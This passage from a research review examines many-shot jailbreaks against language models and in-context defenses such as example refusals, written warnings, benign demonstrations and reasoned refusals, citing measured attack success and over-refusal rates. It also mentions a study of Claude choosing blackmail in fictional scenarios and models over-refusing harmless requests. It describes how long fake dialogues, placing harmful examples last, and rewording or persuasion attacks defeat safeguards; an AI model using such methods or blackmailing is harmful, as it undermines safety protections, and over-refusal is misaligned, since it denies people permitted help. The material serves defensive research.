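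The four rules make similar predictions about when harmful examples will jailbreak the undefended model, but their estimates of how many refusals would protect it against 205 such examples differ more than twentyfold. Experiments that use only harmful examples are therefore a poor guide to how well refusals offset them. Arora and colleagues' proportional rule and Bigelow and colleagues' discounted rule both fit such experiments well, including some on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B.

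Slower growth helps a defender only if they can accept a chance of harm above the model's original 1%. When harmful examples and refusals are equally strong, equal numbers cancel exactly under all four rules, so keeping the chance of harm at 1% always takes one refusal per harmful example. Even with separate square roots, holding it to 10% against 205 harmful examples takes about 142 refusals.

### Can a long enough prompt always win?

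Wei and colleagues' theorem closely resembles a more general result that Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. The more general result applies to any text an attacker might write, and it measures length in sentences. The proof again splits the model into a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part. If the ill-behaved part has any weight, however small, some prompt will make the model's next sentence almost as bad, on average, as one from that part alone.

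The proof works by constructing such a prompt out of sentences that the ill-behaved part would write. Each sentence raises that part's share of the mixture, and the number of sentences needed is at most

(1/β)·[ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

with λ again standing for the starting weight of the bad part. The quantity β does for a sentence what Δ did for a demonstration. It is the least by which each new sentence, on average, favors the ill-behaved part over the well-behaved one on the log scale.

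The result assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, that the ill-behaved part stays bad whatever the prompt contains, and that the attacker has enough room to write. Wolf and colleagues show in an appendix that the result can still hold when the gap between the two parts shrinks toward zero as a power law, because a sum of shrinking steps can grow without limit, as a square root does. To avoid this result, a developer would have to remove the bad behavior entirely or cap the total evidence that a prompt can supply. Wolf and colleagues mention the crudest cap, a limit on prompt length.

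They also tried the construction on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from 2023. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved part of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable attitudes and used its sentences as the attack. The original model began to express those attitudes after about three sentences. Claude 2.0 usually needed dozens of demonstrations before it gave dangerous answers, but it is much easier to get a disagreeable opinion out of a model than instructions for a crime.

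A second theorem covers prompts that begin with the developer's text. If that text is s sentences long, the attacker needs at most about (β′/β)·s more sentences than they would without it, plus a term that grows as the square root of s. β′ is the most by which a sentence of the developer's text favors the well-behaved part, on average. In the Llama experiment, β′/β was 1.5, and the paper elsewhere gives a range of 2 to 3. For each sentence the developer writes, the attacker therefore needs at most about two or three more. In practice, the model's default safety prompt delayed the attack by about one sentence.

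So the limit still holds when the defender writes a fixed opening, given the theorem's extra assumptions about how the two parts relate. The theorem guarantees that an attack of a certain length exists, but a shorter one might work just as well. Developers therefore can't conclude from it that doubling the safe text will double the length of the attack needed.

Conversations are slightly more favorable to the defender than single prompts. When an attacker spreads the prompt over several turns, the model's early replies are probably refusals, which stay in the transcript as evidence for the well-behaved part. For Wolf and colleagues' guarantee to hold, the attacker must then add text in proportion to what the model has written. A many-shot attacker avoids this by inventing the whole conversation and sending it at once.

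The proof assumes that the attacker writes after the defender and can write as much as needed. Under simple counting, a defender who could see the attack and then add an equal number of refusals would restore the original odds. A defender with a fixed opening has to prepare for the longest attack that fits in the context window. A million-token window holds about 2,900 demonstrations of the length used on Claude 2.0, so the opening would need about 1,450 refusals, which would fill half the window before every user's message.

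### Where counting breaks down

Vicuna's results allow a rough test of the rules for mixed prompts. The square root with γ = 2 fitted its harmful-only results up to ten demonstrations, so the same fit should predict the results when refusals are added. With two refusals and ten harmful demonstrations, separate counting predicts a success rate of 25% and discounting by the total predicts 51%, while Wei and colleagues measured 56%. With one refusal and five harmful demonstrations, the predictions are 11% and 21%, and the measured rate was 38%. Both rules overestimate how much the refusals reduce the success rate, and separate counting overestimates it more.

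One explanation is that a refusal is weaker evidence than a harmful reply. A safety-trained model refuses harmful requests anyway, so another refusal in the prompt is unsurprising, while a harmful reply under the assistant's name is very surprising. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, since the two kinds of example can have different values of Δ. But the mixed-case formula assumes a single Δ for both. If the values differ, the defender has to measure each one before using the formula to predict anything.

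Both assistants in Wei and colleagues' mixture would answer a harmless question in much the same way, so a benign demonstration should provide almost no evidence for either one. But Dai and Patel found that benign demonstrations made two of their four models noticeably less likely to answer harmful questions. Adding a third kind of assistant to the mixture might account for that, but it would also add parameters to fit.

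Order effects are harder to explain by counting evidence. Dai and Patel changed Gemma-4-31B's rate of harmful answers by 35 percentage points just by rearranging the same 64 demonstrations, and the rate was highest when the harmful ones came last. Simple counting predicts no change, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had already found this kind of problem in much simpler settings. They used data whose order carries no information, such as patients' results in a drug trial. On such data, a Bayesian learner should satisfy the martingale property. If it uses its own predictions to invent results for more patients and adds them to the data, its prediction for the next real patient should stay the same on average, because the invented results contain no new information.

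Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three artificial tasks and found violations of properties that Bayesian inference requires, particularly when the models generated long runs of data. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference in those settings, but a formula could still be roughly right about averages, which is all that Arora and colleagues claim for theirs.

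The counting formulas have no term for position, so they give the same answer whether the developer's refusals come before or after the attack. Simply giving later examples more weight would not fix this. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) studied models answering questions from documents that contradicted one another, and found that models were less likely to abandon an answer when the evidence for it came first. This order effect runs the other way, possibly because the models were using retrieved documents rather than demonstrations. Repeating the same evidence also had less effect when the prompt already contained documents on both sides.

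## Twenty refusals against 205 harmful examples, compared with a written warning

Claude 2.0 could take in far longer prompts than Vicuna, so it could be tested with many more examples. Anil and colleagues used it to compare two defenses that add text to the prompt without changing the model. One was Wei and colleagues' in-context defense, which adds examples of refusals, and the other was a short written warning. Against the longest attack, the refusals barely helped, while the warning stopped almost every jailbreak.

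### The two defenses

For the in-context defense, the researchers chose 20 extra harmful questions, recorded Claude 2.0's refusals, checked them by hand, and put the same 20 exchanges in front of every attack.

In a paragraph before the attack, the researchers warned Claude that the next question might be a trick to make it go against its core values, or might be harmless. They asked it to reflect before answering and said it was free to refuse. After the attack, they added the line "Remember, only reply if it does not conflict with your principles." Neither part of the warning mentions example dialogues, so a developer who had never heard of many-shot jailbreaks could have written it.

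The researchers tried attacks of 8 to 205 harmful demonstrations on 256 harmful test questions. These are the results for the longest attack:

| Defense | Attack success rate | Harmful questions answered, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | about 156 |
| 20 refusals in front | 54% | about 138 |
| Warning before and after | 2% | about 5 |

At the shorter lengths, too, the refusals made only a small difference and the warning kept the success rate low.

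The paper's main text says that these percentages are for questions about deception, but its appendix describes questions from every category of harm. The undefended rate of 61% fits the appendix better, because in the paper's main results, 205 demonstrations succeeded 59.2% of the time on average across the four categories and 72.7% of the time on deceptive requests. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the defenses, but it is a reason not to compare the 61% with the other results for deception.

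With 256 questions, chance could plausibly produce a seven-point gap at a single length. But the refusals helped a little at every length, so their effect is probably real. The warning's effect is far too large to be due to chance.

A more serious gap is that the experiment could not detect over-refusal, because all the test questions were harmful. Anil and colleagues wrote in their summary for Anthropic's website that they were still studying how much such changes to the prompt reduce the model's usefulness.

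### What 200 refusals might have done

The number of refusals stayed at 20 as the number of harmful examples grew. The refusals outnumbered the harmful examples by more than two to one when there were 8, but made up less than a tenth of all the examples in the prompt when there were 205. The small benefit against 205 harmful examples therefore doesn't show that a single refusal has less effect than a single harmful example.

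Measured per example, the refusals may have been fairly effective. Averaged over the four categories, the attack's success rate against Claude 2.0 rose from 46% at 128 demonstrations to 59% at 205. At that rate, a seven-point drop is equivalent to removing about 40 demonstrations, or two for each refusal. That is close to the result on Vicuna, where two refusals offset three or four harmful examples.

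The result also provides another test of the counting rules. Suppose again that the model starts with a 1% chance of harm, and set the strength of each rule so that 205 harmful demonstrations alone succeed 61% of the time. The rules then predict these success rates once the 20 refusals are in place:

| How evidence grows | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the count | 49% |
| Square root, discounted by the total | 44% |
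| Square root, each side separately | 24% |
| Logarithm, each side separately | 8% |

The measured rate was 54%, so all four rules overestimate the effect of the refusals, as the two square-root rules did for Vicuna. The logarithmic rule is the furthest off, and it was the only one under which a few refusals could counter a long attack.

We can only guess what 200 refusals would do. If each further refusal shifted the log-odds as much as the first 20 did on average, 200 refusals would lower the success rate to about 8%. But extra refusals added little in the tests on Vicuna and Llama-3.1-8B.

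Anil and colleagues accept that adding refusals as the attack grows might work. They did not pursue it because they considered it impractical to adjust a defense to the scale of the attack.

Adjusting the number of refusals looks easy. The developer's software receives the whole prompt before the model does, so it could count the tokens and add refusals in proportion. It could do this even if an attacker disguised the demonstrations, because disguising them doesn't hide the prompt's length.

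A harder problem is that legitimate users also send long prompts. The software would add as many example refusals to a lawyer's 70,000-token contract as to an attack of that length, unless it could tell the two apart, and if it could do that reliably, it might as well block the attack. An attack that fills most of the context window may also leave too little room for a matching number of refusals. The conclusion therefore holds up better than the reason given for it, because a defense that grows with the attack is expensive and sometimes impossible, but not especially hard to adjust. The same warning of about 70 words worked against both 8 and 205 demonstrations without any adjustment.

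### Newer tests of written reminders

The warning closely resembles Self-Reminder, a defense from 2023. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) uses Self-Reminder as a baseline and prints a version of its wording, which includes a request that the model be "a responsible ChatGPT" both before and after the user's query.

Self-Reminder has done much worse against long attacks than the Claude 2.0 result would suggest. *PANDAS* (2025) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 harmful questions, alongside two versions of the in-context defense:

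| Defense | 8 harmful demonstrations | 64 harmful demonstrations | 128 harmful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 48% | 42% |
| Self-Reminder | 0% | 42% | 44% |
| Refusal in front, Wei and colleagues' wording | 2% | 48% | 46% |
| Refusal in front, drawn from the study's own data | 10% | 52% | 48% |

Each question is worth two percentage points, so the reminder prevented three jailbreaks at 64 demonstrations, while one more occurred with it at 128. Most of the other gaps are just as small. Still, none of these results is close to the 2% on Claude 2.0, and the refusals from the study's own data slightly raised the jailbreak rate at every length.

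*PANDAS* also tested a strengthened version of the attack. With 8 demonstrations, the reminder lowered the attack's success rate from 18% to 4%. At 128 demonstrations, the rate was 70% with the reminder and 62% without it. Unlike the warning on Claude 2.0, the reminder lost its effect on this model as the number of demonstrations grew.

Reminders have worked better against jailbreaks in general. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, tested nine jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B with Self-Reminder in place. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 20% and averaged 6.4%.

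The survey also measured over-refusal, which the Claude 2.0 experiment did not. On the harmless requests in XSTest, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8% with no defense and 22% with Self-Reminder. Ordinary requests are less likely to trigger mistaken refusals, so most people would notice a smaller change. Anil and colleagues' warning might also cause fewer mistaken refusals because, unlike Self-Reminder, it says the question could be harmless, but nobody seems to have tested this.

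Which of the two defenses works better also varies. When Wei and colleagues attacked Vicuna with an optimized string of characters, a single example refusal protected it much better than a reminder in the system message did. Any explanation of why the warning did much better on Claude 2.0 has to be consistent with results like these.

### Why the warning might have beaten the refusals

One possibility is that a written warning states what it applies to, in this case whatever question comes next, while examples leave the model to work that out. Twenty refusals fit an assistant that always declines harmful requests equally as well as one that declined for a while and then stopped. Once 205 compliant answers follow, the transcript looks like the second kind of assistant.

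But a written rule's effect on a model can change with the surrounding text. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) tested this by telling Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, then adding a sentence and measuring which word the model would produce. Depending on the sentence, the instruction kept its effect, lost some of it or had the opposite effect. The experiment covered only one model and 30 words. Still, if one sentence can reverse an instruction's effect, 205 harmful examples might also overcome a written warning.

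Position probably accounts for part of the gap too. The last line of the warning came just before Claude's answer, while the refusals came nearly 70,000 tokens earlier. Chen and colleagues report that a single refusal placed after the harmful question greatly reduced attack success. The *PANDAS* results also fit this explanation. *PANDAS* describes its reminder as an addition to the system prompt, which would put both the reminder and the refusals before the attack, and the two did about equally badly.

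Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested the effect of position by putting the same text in different places in the input to 14 open models. They gave the models 1,080 tasks with conflicting instructions, such as different naming styles for the fields in a data file. When two instructions came in separate messages, Qwen 3 models usually followed the later one, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed each almost equally often. When a policy in the system message, which came first, conflicted with later text, every Qwen model followed the later text in most cases.

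When instructions conflicted within a single message, though, the models followed the first one between 72% and 95% of the time. Anil and colleagues sent each attack as a single query with warning text before and after it, so this evidence suggests that the opening paragraph may have mattered more than the closing line. The comparison is loose because most of these conflicts had nothing to do with safety, none set an instruction against hundreds of examples, and Claude was not among the models tested.

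The gap may also come from training. Developers train chat models to follow written instructions, and some models may have learned this much more thoroughly than others. In the closest test, *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave a model an instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, and then inserted up to 50 assistant turns in which the model appeared not to follow it.

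*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* reports that, across 13 models and 16 instructions, average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%. The rates had little to do with how capable the models were on standard tests. They vary too much for a written rule alone to be enough to override examples. Differences in training are the most likely cause, and they could also explain why a warning worked on Claude 2.0 and a reminder failed on Llama-3.1-8B. However, the competing patterns were harmless, so instructions such as which language to use lacked the support that safety training gives a warning against harmful answers.

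An experiment could separate these explanations by placing the same warning and the same refusals before the attack, after it, and in both places, with attacks of 8 to several hundred demonstrations. Refusals placed after the attack should work about as well as the warning if position explains the difference, but the warning should work better in every position if its advantage comes from stating a rule. Repeating the test at several stages of one model's instruction training would show whether the warning's advantage develops during that training.

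The design would also need harmless filler of the same length as a control, and harmless questions to measure over-refusal. It should include a condition that combines both defenses, because Wang and colleagues found that refusals can make some written safety messages less effective. Researchers have run parts of this experiment, but apparently nobody has run all of it on a many-shot attack.

### Reminders in deployed products

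Anthropic now adds written reminders to conversations in its own apps. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists six, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a long-conversation reminder. Anthropic may send one when a classifier flags a message or another condition is met. It therefore already adjusts its defensive text to the conversation by choosing which reminder to add, but it doesn't scale the amount of text.

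The long-conversation reminder is added at the end of the person's message, where the last line of the 2024 warning was. According to the Claude Opus 4.7 prompt in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), the reminder is meant to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations. That purpose would include conversations that drift for innocent reasons, and the prompt doesn't mention many-shot jailbreaks.

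Neither prompt includes the wording of the reminder. Partly because Claude described rules that the published version lacks, Willison (2026) concludes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic leaves crucial parts of the full prompt unpublished. Without the wording or any published test, we can't treat the use of these reminders as evidence that they stop long attacks.

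Users can forge reminders that appear inside their own messages. In its prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that it will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions, and that Claude should be cautious about tagged text in the user's turn, even if it is labeled as coming from Anthropic. This gives Claude a reason to distrust any forged reminder that would help an attacker.

The published prompts cover the apps but not the API, where an attacker can insert fake assistant turns. Developers who build on the API have to write their own reminders. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains how to add a system message after the user's turn. This message takes priority over user text and earlier system messages. The closing line in the 2024 experiment did not have that priority because it was part of the user's prompt. An attacker who writes the calling program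 will leave the reminder out.

Putting reminders at the end also costs less, because providers can reuse their stored processing of the earlier part of the prompt. A change near the start makes them process everything after it again. In August 2026 Anthropic began testing system messages that appear for only one turn, so that reminders don't pile up over a long conversation.

Pydantic, which makes software for building AI agents, has arrived at nearly the same design. According to its documentation, a single system prompt at the start is not enough for extended work. Its tool adds reminders to the end of a request, either on a schedule or when the program detects some condition, and leaves them out of the saved history. Unlike Anthropic's late system messages, these reminders are sent as user text.

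A reminder sent as a system message can still fail if the model mistakes it for an attack. Anthropic trains Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist instructions hidden in tool output, and warns that they may therefore ignore a genuine system message that comes right after tool output.

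## Which good examples help: refusals, reasons or ordinary helpful answers

A developer's examples can be ordinary helpful answers instead of refusals. The library's chatbot could open every prompt with questions about opening hours and lost cards, each followed by a helpful answer. Many developers already include a few of these benign demonstrations to show the style they want. They could easily backfire because, like the attacker's examples, they show the assistant doing what users ask. Benign demonstrations made jailbreaks less likely to succeed on two of the four models Dai and Patel tested.

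### Helpful answers as a counterweight

Dai and Patel began with three hypotheses about what a model learns from a prompt that mixes benign and harmful demonstrations. Under the total-count hypothesis, the model learns only that the assistant complies, so a cake recipe strengthens the attack as much as bomb instructions do. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, benign demonstrations have no effect, because the model already expects an assistant to answer harmless questions. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds affect the attack but by different amounts, and benign demonstrations could strengthen or weaken it.

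The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of a conversation, first the benign ones and then the harmful ones, followed by a harmful test question. The benign requests came mainly from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. A copy of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed wrote the answers to both kinds of request. The researchers asked each of the 1,404 test questions twice, with different random demonstrations each time. An automated judge counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, even if it was vague or useless.

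The first test kept the total number of demonstrations fixed, at totals from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share from none to all. The share made a difference at every total on the three susceptible models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, and at the larger totals even on GPT-OSS-20B. This rules out the hypothesis that only the total number of demonstrations matters.

For the second test, Dai and Patel used 8, 16 or 32 harmful demonstrations and added varying numbers of benign ones. They fitted the results with a regression:

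logit P = β0 + β1·log(N_h + 1) + β2·log(N_b + 1)

P is the chance that the model answers a harmful question, and logit P is its log-odds. N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations. Benign demonstrations protect the model if β2 is negative, help the attacker if it is positive, and have no effect if it is zero.

| Model | β2 | What 64 benign demonstrations do to a 50% compliance rate |
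|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | lower it to 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | lower it to 32% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | leave it at about 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | raise it to 53% |

The last column is calculated from the formula. For Gemma, 64 benign demonstrations change the log-odds by −0.201 × ln 65, or −0.84. This multiplies the odds by 0.43, so a 50% rate falls to 30%. The paper doesn't name the base of its logarithm, so the calculation uses the natural logarithm, as is usual in regression. With base 10, Gemma's rate would fall only to 41%. The study included prompts with as many as 128 benign demonstrations, so 64 is within the range it tested, but the regression covers only attacks with up to 32 harmful ones.

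Most of the benefit comes early. On Gemma, 16 benign demonstrations would lower a 50% rate to 36%. The first demonstration cuts the odds by 13%, as much as increasing the number from 64 to 128.

The effects on Gemma and Llama are too large to be due to chance. The effect on GPT-OSS is less certain, because its p-value is 0.011 and the test treats about 42,000 replies as independent even though they all answer the same 1,404 questions.

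Dai and Patel suggest that helpful answers make a model refuse more because some models infer a "helpful and harmless" character from ordinary exchanges, and this character refuses harmful requests. A simpler explanation is that benign demonstrations dilute the effect of the harmful ones. Under Bigelow and colleagues' rule, for instance, every added example weakens all the others, even if it provides no evidence.

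But diluting an attack could at most return a model to the rate at which it answers harmful questions without any demonstrations. For Llama, that rate was 34%. With 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, it answered only 16% to 20% of the harmful questions in three of the orders that the researchers tried. Benign demonstrations therefore seem to make Llama more likely to refuse, beyond diluting the harmful ones. Any long, innocent text might have the same effect, since the study had no neutral filler for comparison.

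The researchers repeated the first test with two other kinds of benign request. Some were harmless but sounded dangerous. Others were harmful requests that a model had rewritten to be innocent, for example by changing a question about building a bomb into one about building a PC. The three susceptible models gave similar results with both kinds, which suggests that they respond to whether a request is harmful rather than to its topic or phrasing. However, Dai and Patel report this check only for the first test, and the second test was the one that isolated the effect of benign demonstrations.

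### The attacker's examples come last

A developer who writes only the start of the prompt will find it harder to offset harmful examples with good ones, because the attacker's examples come later. Dai and Patel arranged 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations in five ways. On the three susceptible models, compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last, next to the question. It was lowest, at almost the same rates, when they came first or when benign ones surrounded them. Random and alternating orders fell in between. The gap between the best and worst orders was 35 points on Gemma, about 19 on Llama and about 13 on OLMo.

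When an attacker writes after the developer, the harmful demonstrations automatically come last. The regression used that order too, so its estimates already include the developer's disadvantage. Many attacks still succeeded despite the benign demonstrations. With 48 benign demonstrations followed by 16 harmful ones, Gemma answered 51% of the harmful questions, compared with 22% with no demonstrations. The regression implies that it would have answered about 70% without the benign ones. In the other four orders, the same mix produced rates of only 22% to 32%.

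The company running the model can sometimes put benign demonstrations closer to the question. If an attacker sends fake turns through a programming interface, the company could insert benign exchanges just before the final user message. If the attacker types the whole dialogue into one message, with the question at the end, the company can't insert anything between the dialogue and the question, and can only add text after the message. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a single refusal placed there worked far better than one at the start or in the middle.

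The wording of demonstrations also matters, but its effect is hard to predict. When every demonstrated answer began with "Sure I can help with that!", compliance with harmful questions rose by 9 to 16 points on Llama and OLMo but fell by 19 to 23 points on Gemma. The phrase appeared in both the harmful and benign demonstrations, so these results don't show what it would do in a developer's examples alone. They do suggest that stock openings are worth testing before use.

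### When benign examples stop helping the attacker

OLMo's developers publish the model at several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could look for the stage at which the effect of benign demonstrations changes. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample answers, β2 was +0.092, so 64 benign demonstrations would raise a 50% compliance rate to 59%. The next stage, direct preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. After that stage, β2 was −0.011, too small to distinguish from zero, and it stayed there after a final round of reinforcement learning.

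The early model may have learned to be cooperative in general, and preference training may then have separated this from cooperation with harmful requests. Dai and Patel say that they observed a change in behavior and don't know what changed inside the model. They also have evidence from only one model family, because most developers don't release intermediate versions. Preference training only removed a bad effect from OLMo, so it doesn't explain why benign demonstrations actively protect Llama and Gemma.

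Dai and Patel leave open whether developers could use benign demonstrations as a defense. This would take little extra work for a developer who wants example answers in the prompt anyway. But the developer would have to test the exact model first, since the same demonstrations had no effect on OLMo and may have slightly hurt GPT-OSS.

The protection would also weaken quickly as attacks grew. The speed depends on β1, the weight of the harmful demonstrations, which we can estimate from the study's other results. When the mix changed from 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations to 48 harmful and 16 benign, Gemma's compliance rate rose from 51% to 68%. With β2 at −0.201, that implies a β1 of roughly 0.5. Llama's rates for the same two mixes, 23% and 51%, imply roughly 1. On this logarithmic scale, a harmful demonstration counts for more than twice as much as a benign one on Gemma and more than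 five times as much on Llama.

If an attacker then doubles the number of harmful demonstrations, a developer who started with 64 benign ones would need about 330 on Gemma and about 2,700 on Llama to cancel the increase. These numbers extend the formula far beyond the tested range, so they are only a guide to the direction. Still, they are further evidence that benign demonstrations are much weaker than harmful ones, contrary to the logarithmic counting rule, which gave both equal strength.

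### Helpful answers compared with refusals

Dai and Patel's prompts contained no refusals, so we can't tell from them which kind of good example works better. Wang and colleagues compared refusals with ordinary helpful answers, but only against other kinds of jailbreak. To each of their two system messages, they added either three refusals or three benign exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France. The table shows how each addition changed the jailbreaks' success rate on AdvBench, in percentage points, so negative numbers mean a safer model.

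| Model | "Safe assistant" message, benign examples | "Safe assistant" message, refusals | "Safe answers" task message, benign examples | "Safe answers" task message, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | −4.3 | −3.9 | +1.9 | +3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.0 | +1.9 | −4.7 | +10.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | +5.0 | +13.2 | +4.9 | +15.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | +0.4 | −2.2 | +9.7 | −0.1 |
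| Qwen-7B-Chat | −0.6 | −4.5 | +21.2 | +13.6 |

Which kind of example worked better depended on the model, not the system message. With both messages, benign examples did better than refusals in the first three rows, and refusals did better in the last two. The last two models date from 2023 and the others are newer, so training may have changed which kind of example a model responds to, but five rows are weak evidence.

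Neither kind of example reliably helped. On average across four benchmarks, all four combinations raised the jailbreaks' success rate slightly, by 0.6 to 4.0 points, but the results varied so much that these averages mean little. Some of the increase came from the version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering. Without it, benign examples under the "safe assistant" message would have lowered the success rate by about 0.8 points on average.

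### Refusals that give reasons

Most of the refusals in these experiments, including Wei and colleagues' bomb example, came with a short reason. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the assistant adds that hacking an account violates the owner's privacy. So a complete lack of reasons can't explain the weak results for refusals. The experiments don't show whether the reason or the refusal itself is responsible for any effect the examples have.

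Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two. They split a typical reply to a harmful request into a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They then built prompts for two base models, which have had no training as assistants. Each prompt contained three ordinary helpful exchanges and two safety examples. The safety examples had only the stock refusal, only the reason, or both. The table gives the share of test questions that each model answered:

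| Model | Safety examples | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal only | 6% | 1% | 58% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reason only | 6% | 6% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 4% | 3% | 52% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal only | 0% | 1% | 52% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B | Reason only | 0% | 4% | 72% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 0% | 4% | 49% | 48% |

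Giving only the reason reduced over-refusal, raising the share of harmless questions the models answered by 15 to 23 percentage points compared with bare refusals. It also slightly raised the rate of harmful answers on one of the two harmful sets. Adding a reason to a stock refusal did not reduce over-refusal, so the improvement came from leaving out the refusal.

Kim and Kim think that stock refusals teach a model to react to alarming words. Their evidence comes from fine-tuning. When they replaced the refusal with the opening "Thank you for asking!", their Llama model still answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 71% when the examples had no fixed opening. A repeated first line seems to be enough to cause mistaken refusals, whatever the line is. They also found that reasons naming the particular danger caused fewer mistaken refusals than general ones about "such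 a request", but slightly increased the number of harmful answers. A developer adding safe demonstrations could easily apply both findings by varying the openings and making the reasons specific.

The tests of harmful questions in Kim and Kim's prompts used plain requests with no jailbreak. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tried a more elaborate kind of reasoning against two jailbreaks. One, PAIR, uses a second model to keep rewording a request until it works. The other, PAP, disguises the request with persuasion and misrepresentation. The researchers told each model to think through its safety principles before answering, and supplied the principles either as a long list of rules or as a few simple rules with worked cases. These are the attack success rates:

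| Model | Attack | No added text | Long rules | Simple rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAP | 19% | 62% | 56% |
| Llama-3-70B | PAIR | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| Llama-3-70B | PAP | 39% | 51% | 39% |
| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 84% | 56% | 48% |
| Deepthought-8B | PAP | 49% | 27% | 20% |

Reasoning from cases always worked better than reasoning from long rules. But on the two Llama models, both kinds of reasoning usually made the jailbreaks more successful, sometimes by a lot. Reasoning helped only Deepthought-8B, which its developer had trained to reason before answering. Without a jailbreak, the cases reduced harmful answers to nearly zero on all three models, so a test with only plain requests would have missed the increase in successful jailbreaks.

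The instruction to reason out loud, rather than the rules or cases, may cause part of the harm on Llama. A clever jailbreak supplies an innocent-sounding purpose, and a model that discusses the request at length has more chances to accept that purpose. Demonstrations with reasons already written out don't force the model to reason out loud, although it might copy the habit. The long rules also made all three models less helpful with safe requests.

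### Would reasons hold up against a many-shot attack?

None of these comparisons included a many-shot attack, and no published comparison seems to. The argument that reasons should help rests mostly on research on training, where there is more evidence that a model generalizes better when it learns why a behavior is right.

Examples alone may not be enough, because what a model learns from them can depend on the reasons it has been given. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before this training, one copy had read documents that explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and clothes, while the second took more pro-American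 positions on politics.

Bare refusals are also ambiguous. They could come from an assistant that later stops refusing, or from one that merely dislikes certain topics. Stated reasons rule out some of these possibilities, and they would apply to the attacker's question as much as to the developer's examples.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a large effect of this sort in a different setting. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Kim and Kim found a similar pattern when they tested fine-tuned models on jailbreaks. Averaged over four sets of jailbreaks,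 the Mistral model answered 27% of harmful requests after training on bare refusals, 16% after training on refusals with reasons, and 15% after training on the reasons alone. The differences were smaller on Llama.

These results may not carry over to prompts. Kutasov and colleagues' transcripts came to 30 million tokens, thirty times the capacity of a million-token context window, and training changed the model's weights before any test. To work in a prompt, reasons have to outweigh the attacker's examples, which influence the same answer. Reasons at the start of the prompt also have the same disadvantage of position as benign demonstrations.

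Even in training, bare refusals sometimes work better than reasoning. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Deepthought-8B on either direct refusals or reasoning from cases, then tested each model against both jailbreaks. Direct refusals gave the lower attack success rate in three of the four comparisons. On Deepthought, PAP succeeded 6% of the time after training on refusals and 31% after training on reasoning. However, the refusal-trained models also turned away many more harmless requests.

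A stock refusal may also have an advantage against many-shot jailbreaks. Kim and Kim found that fine-tuning on replies with a fixed refusal makes a model more certain of its first word when it meets a harmful request, and a many-shot jailbreak has to change that word from an apology to an agreement. A model that opens with an explanation is less committed to refusing, and could more easily slide from describing a danger into describing how to cause it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

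Developers' examples might work differently in models that reason before answering, because these models write their own text between the attack and the reply. *RAPO* (2026) treats each safety judgment in a model's reasoning as a kind of demonstration that the model gives itself. Such a judgment would come after all of the attacker's examples, which is the best possible position. If a developer's reasoned refusals led the model to write a safety judgment every time, those refusals could work even from the start of the prompt. Jin and colleagues' results for Deepthought are consistent with this, but Wang and colleagues' results for the reasoning version of Qwen3 are not, so it can't be true of every reasoning model.

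A refusal with two or three sentences of explanation can take several times as many tokens as a bare one, so a developer with a fixed number of tokens has to choose between a few reasoned examples and many short ones. Comparing one reasoned refusal with one bare refusal would therefore favor the reasoned one. A fair test would give the same number of tokens to reasoned refusals, bare refusals and ordinary helpful answers.

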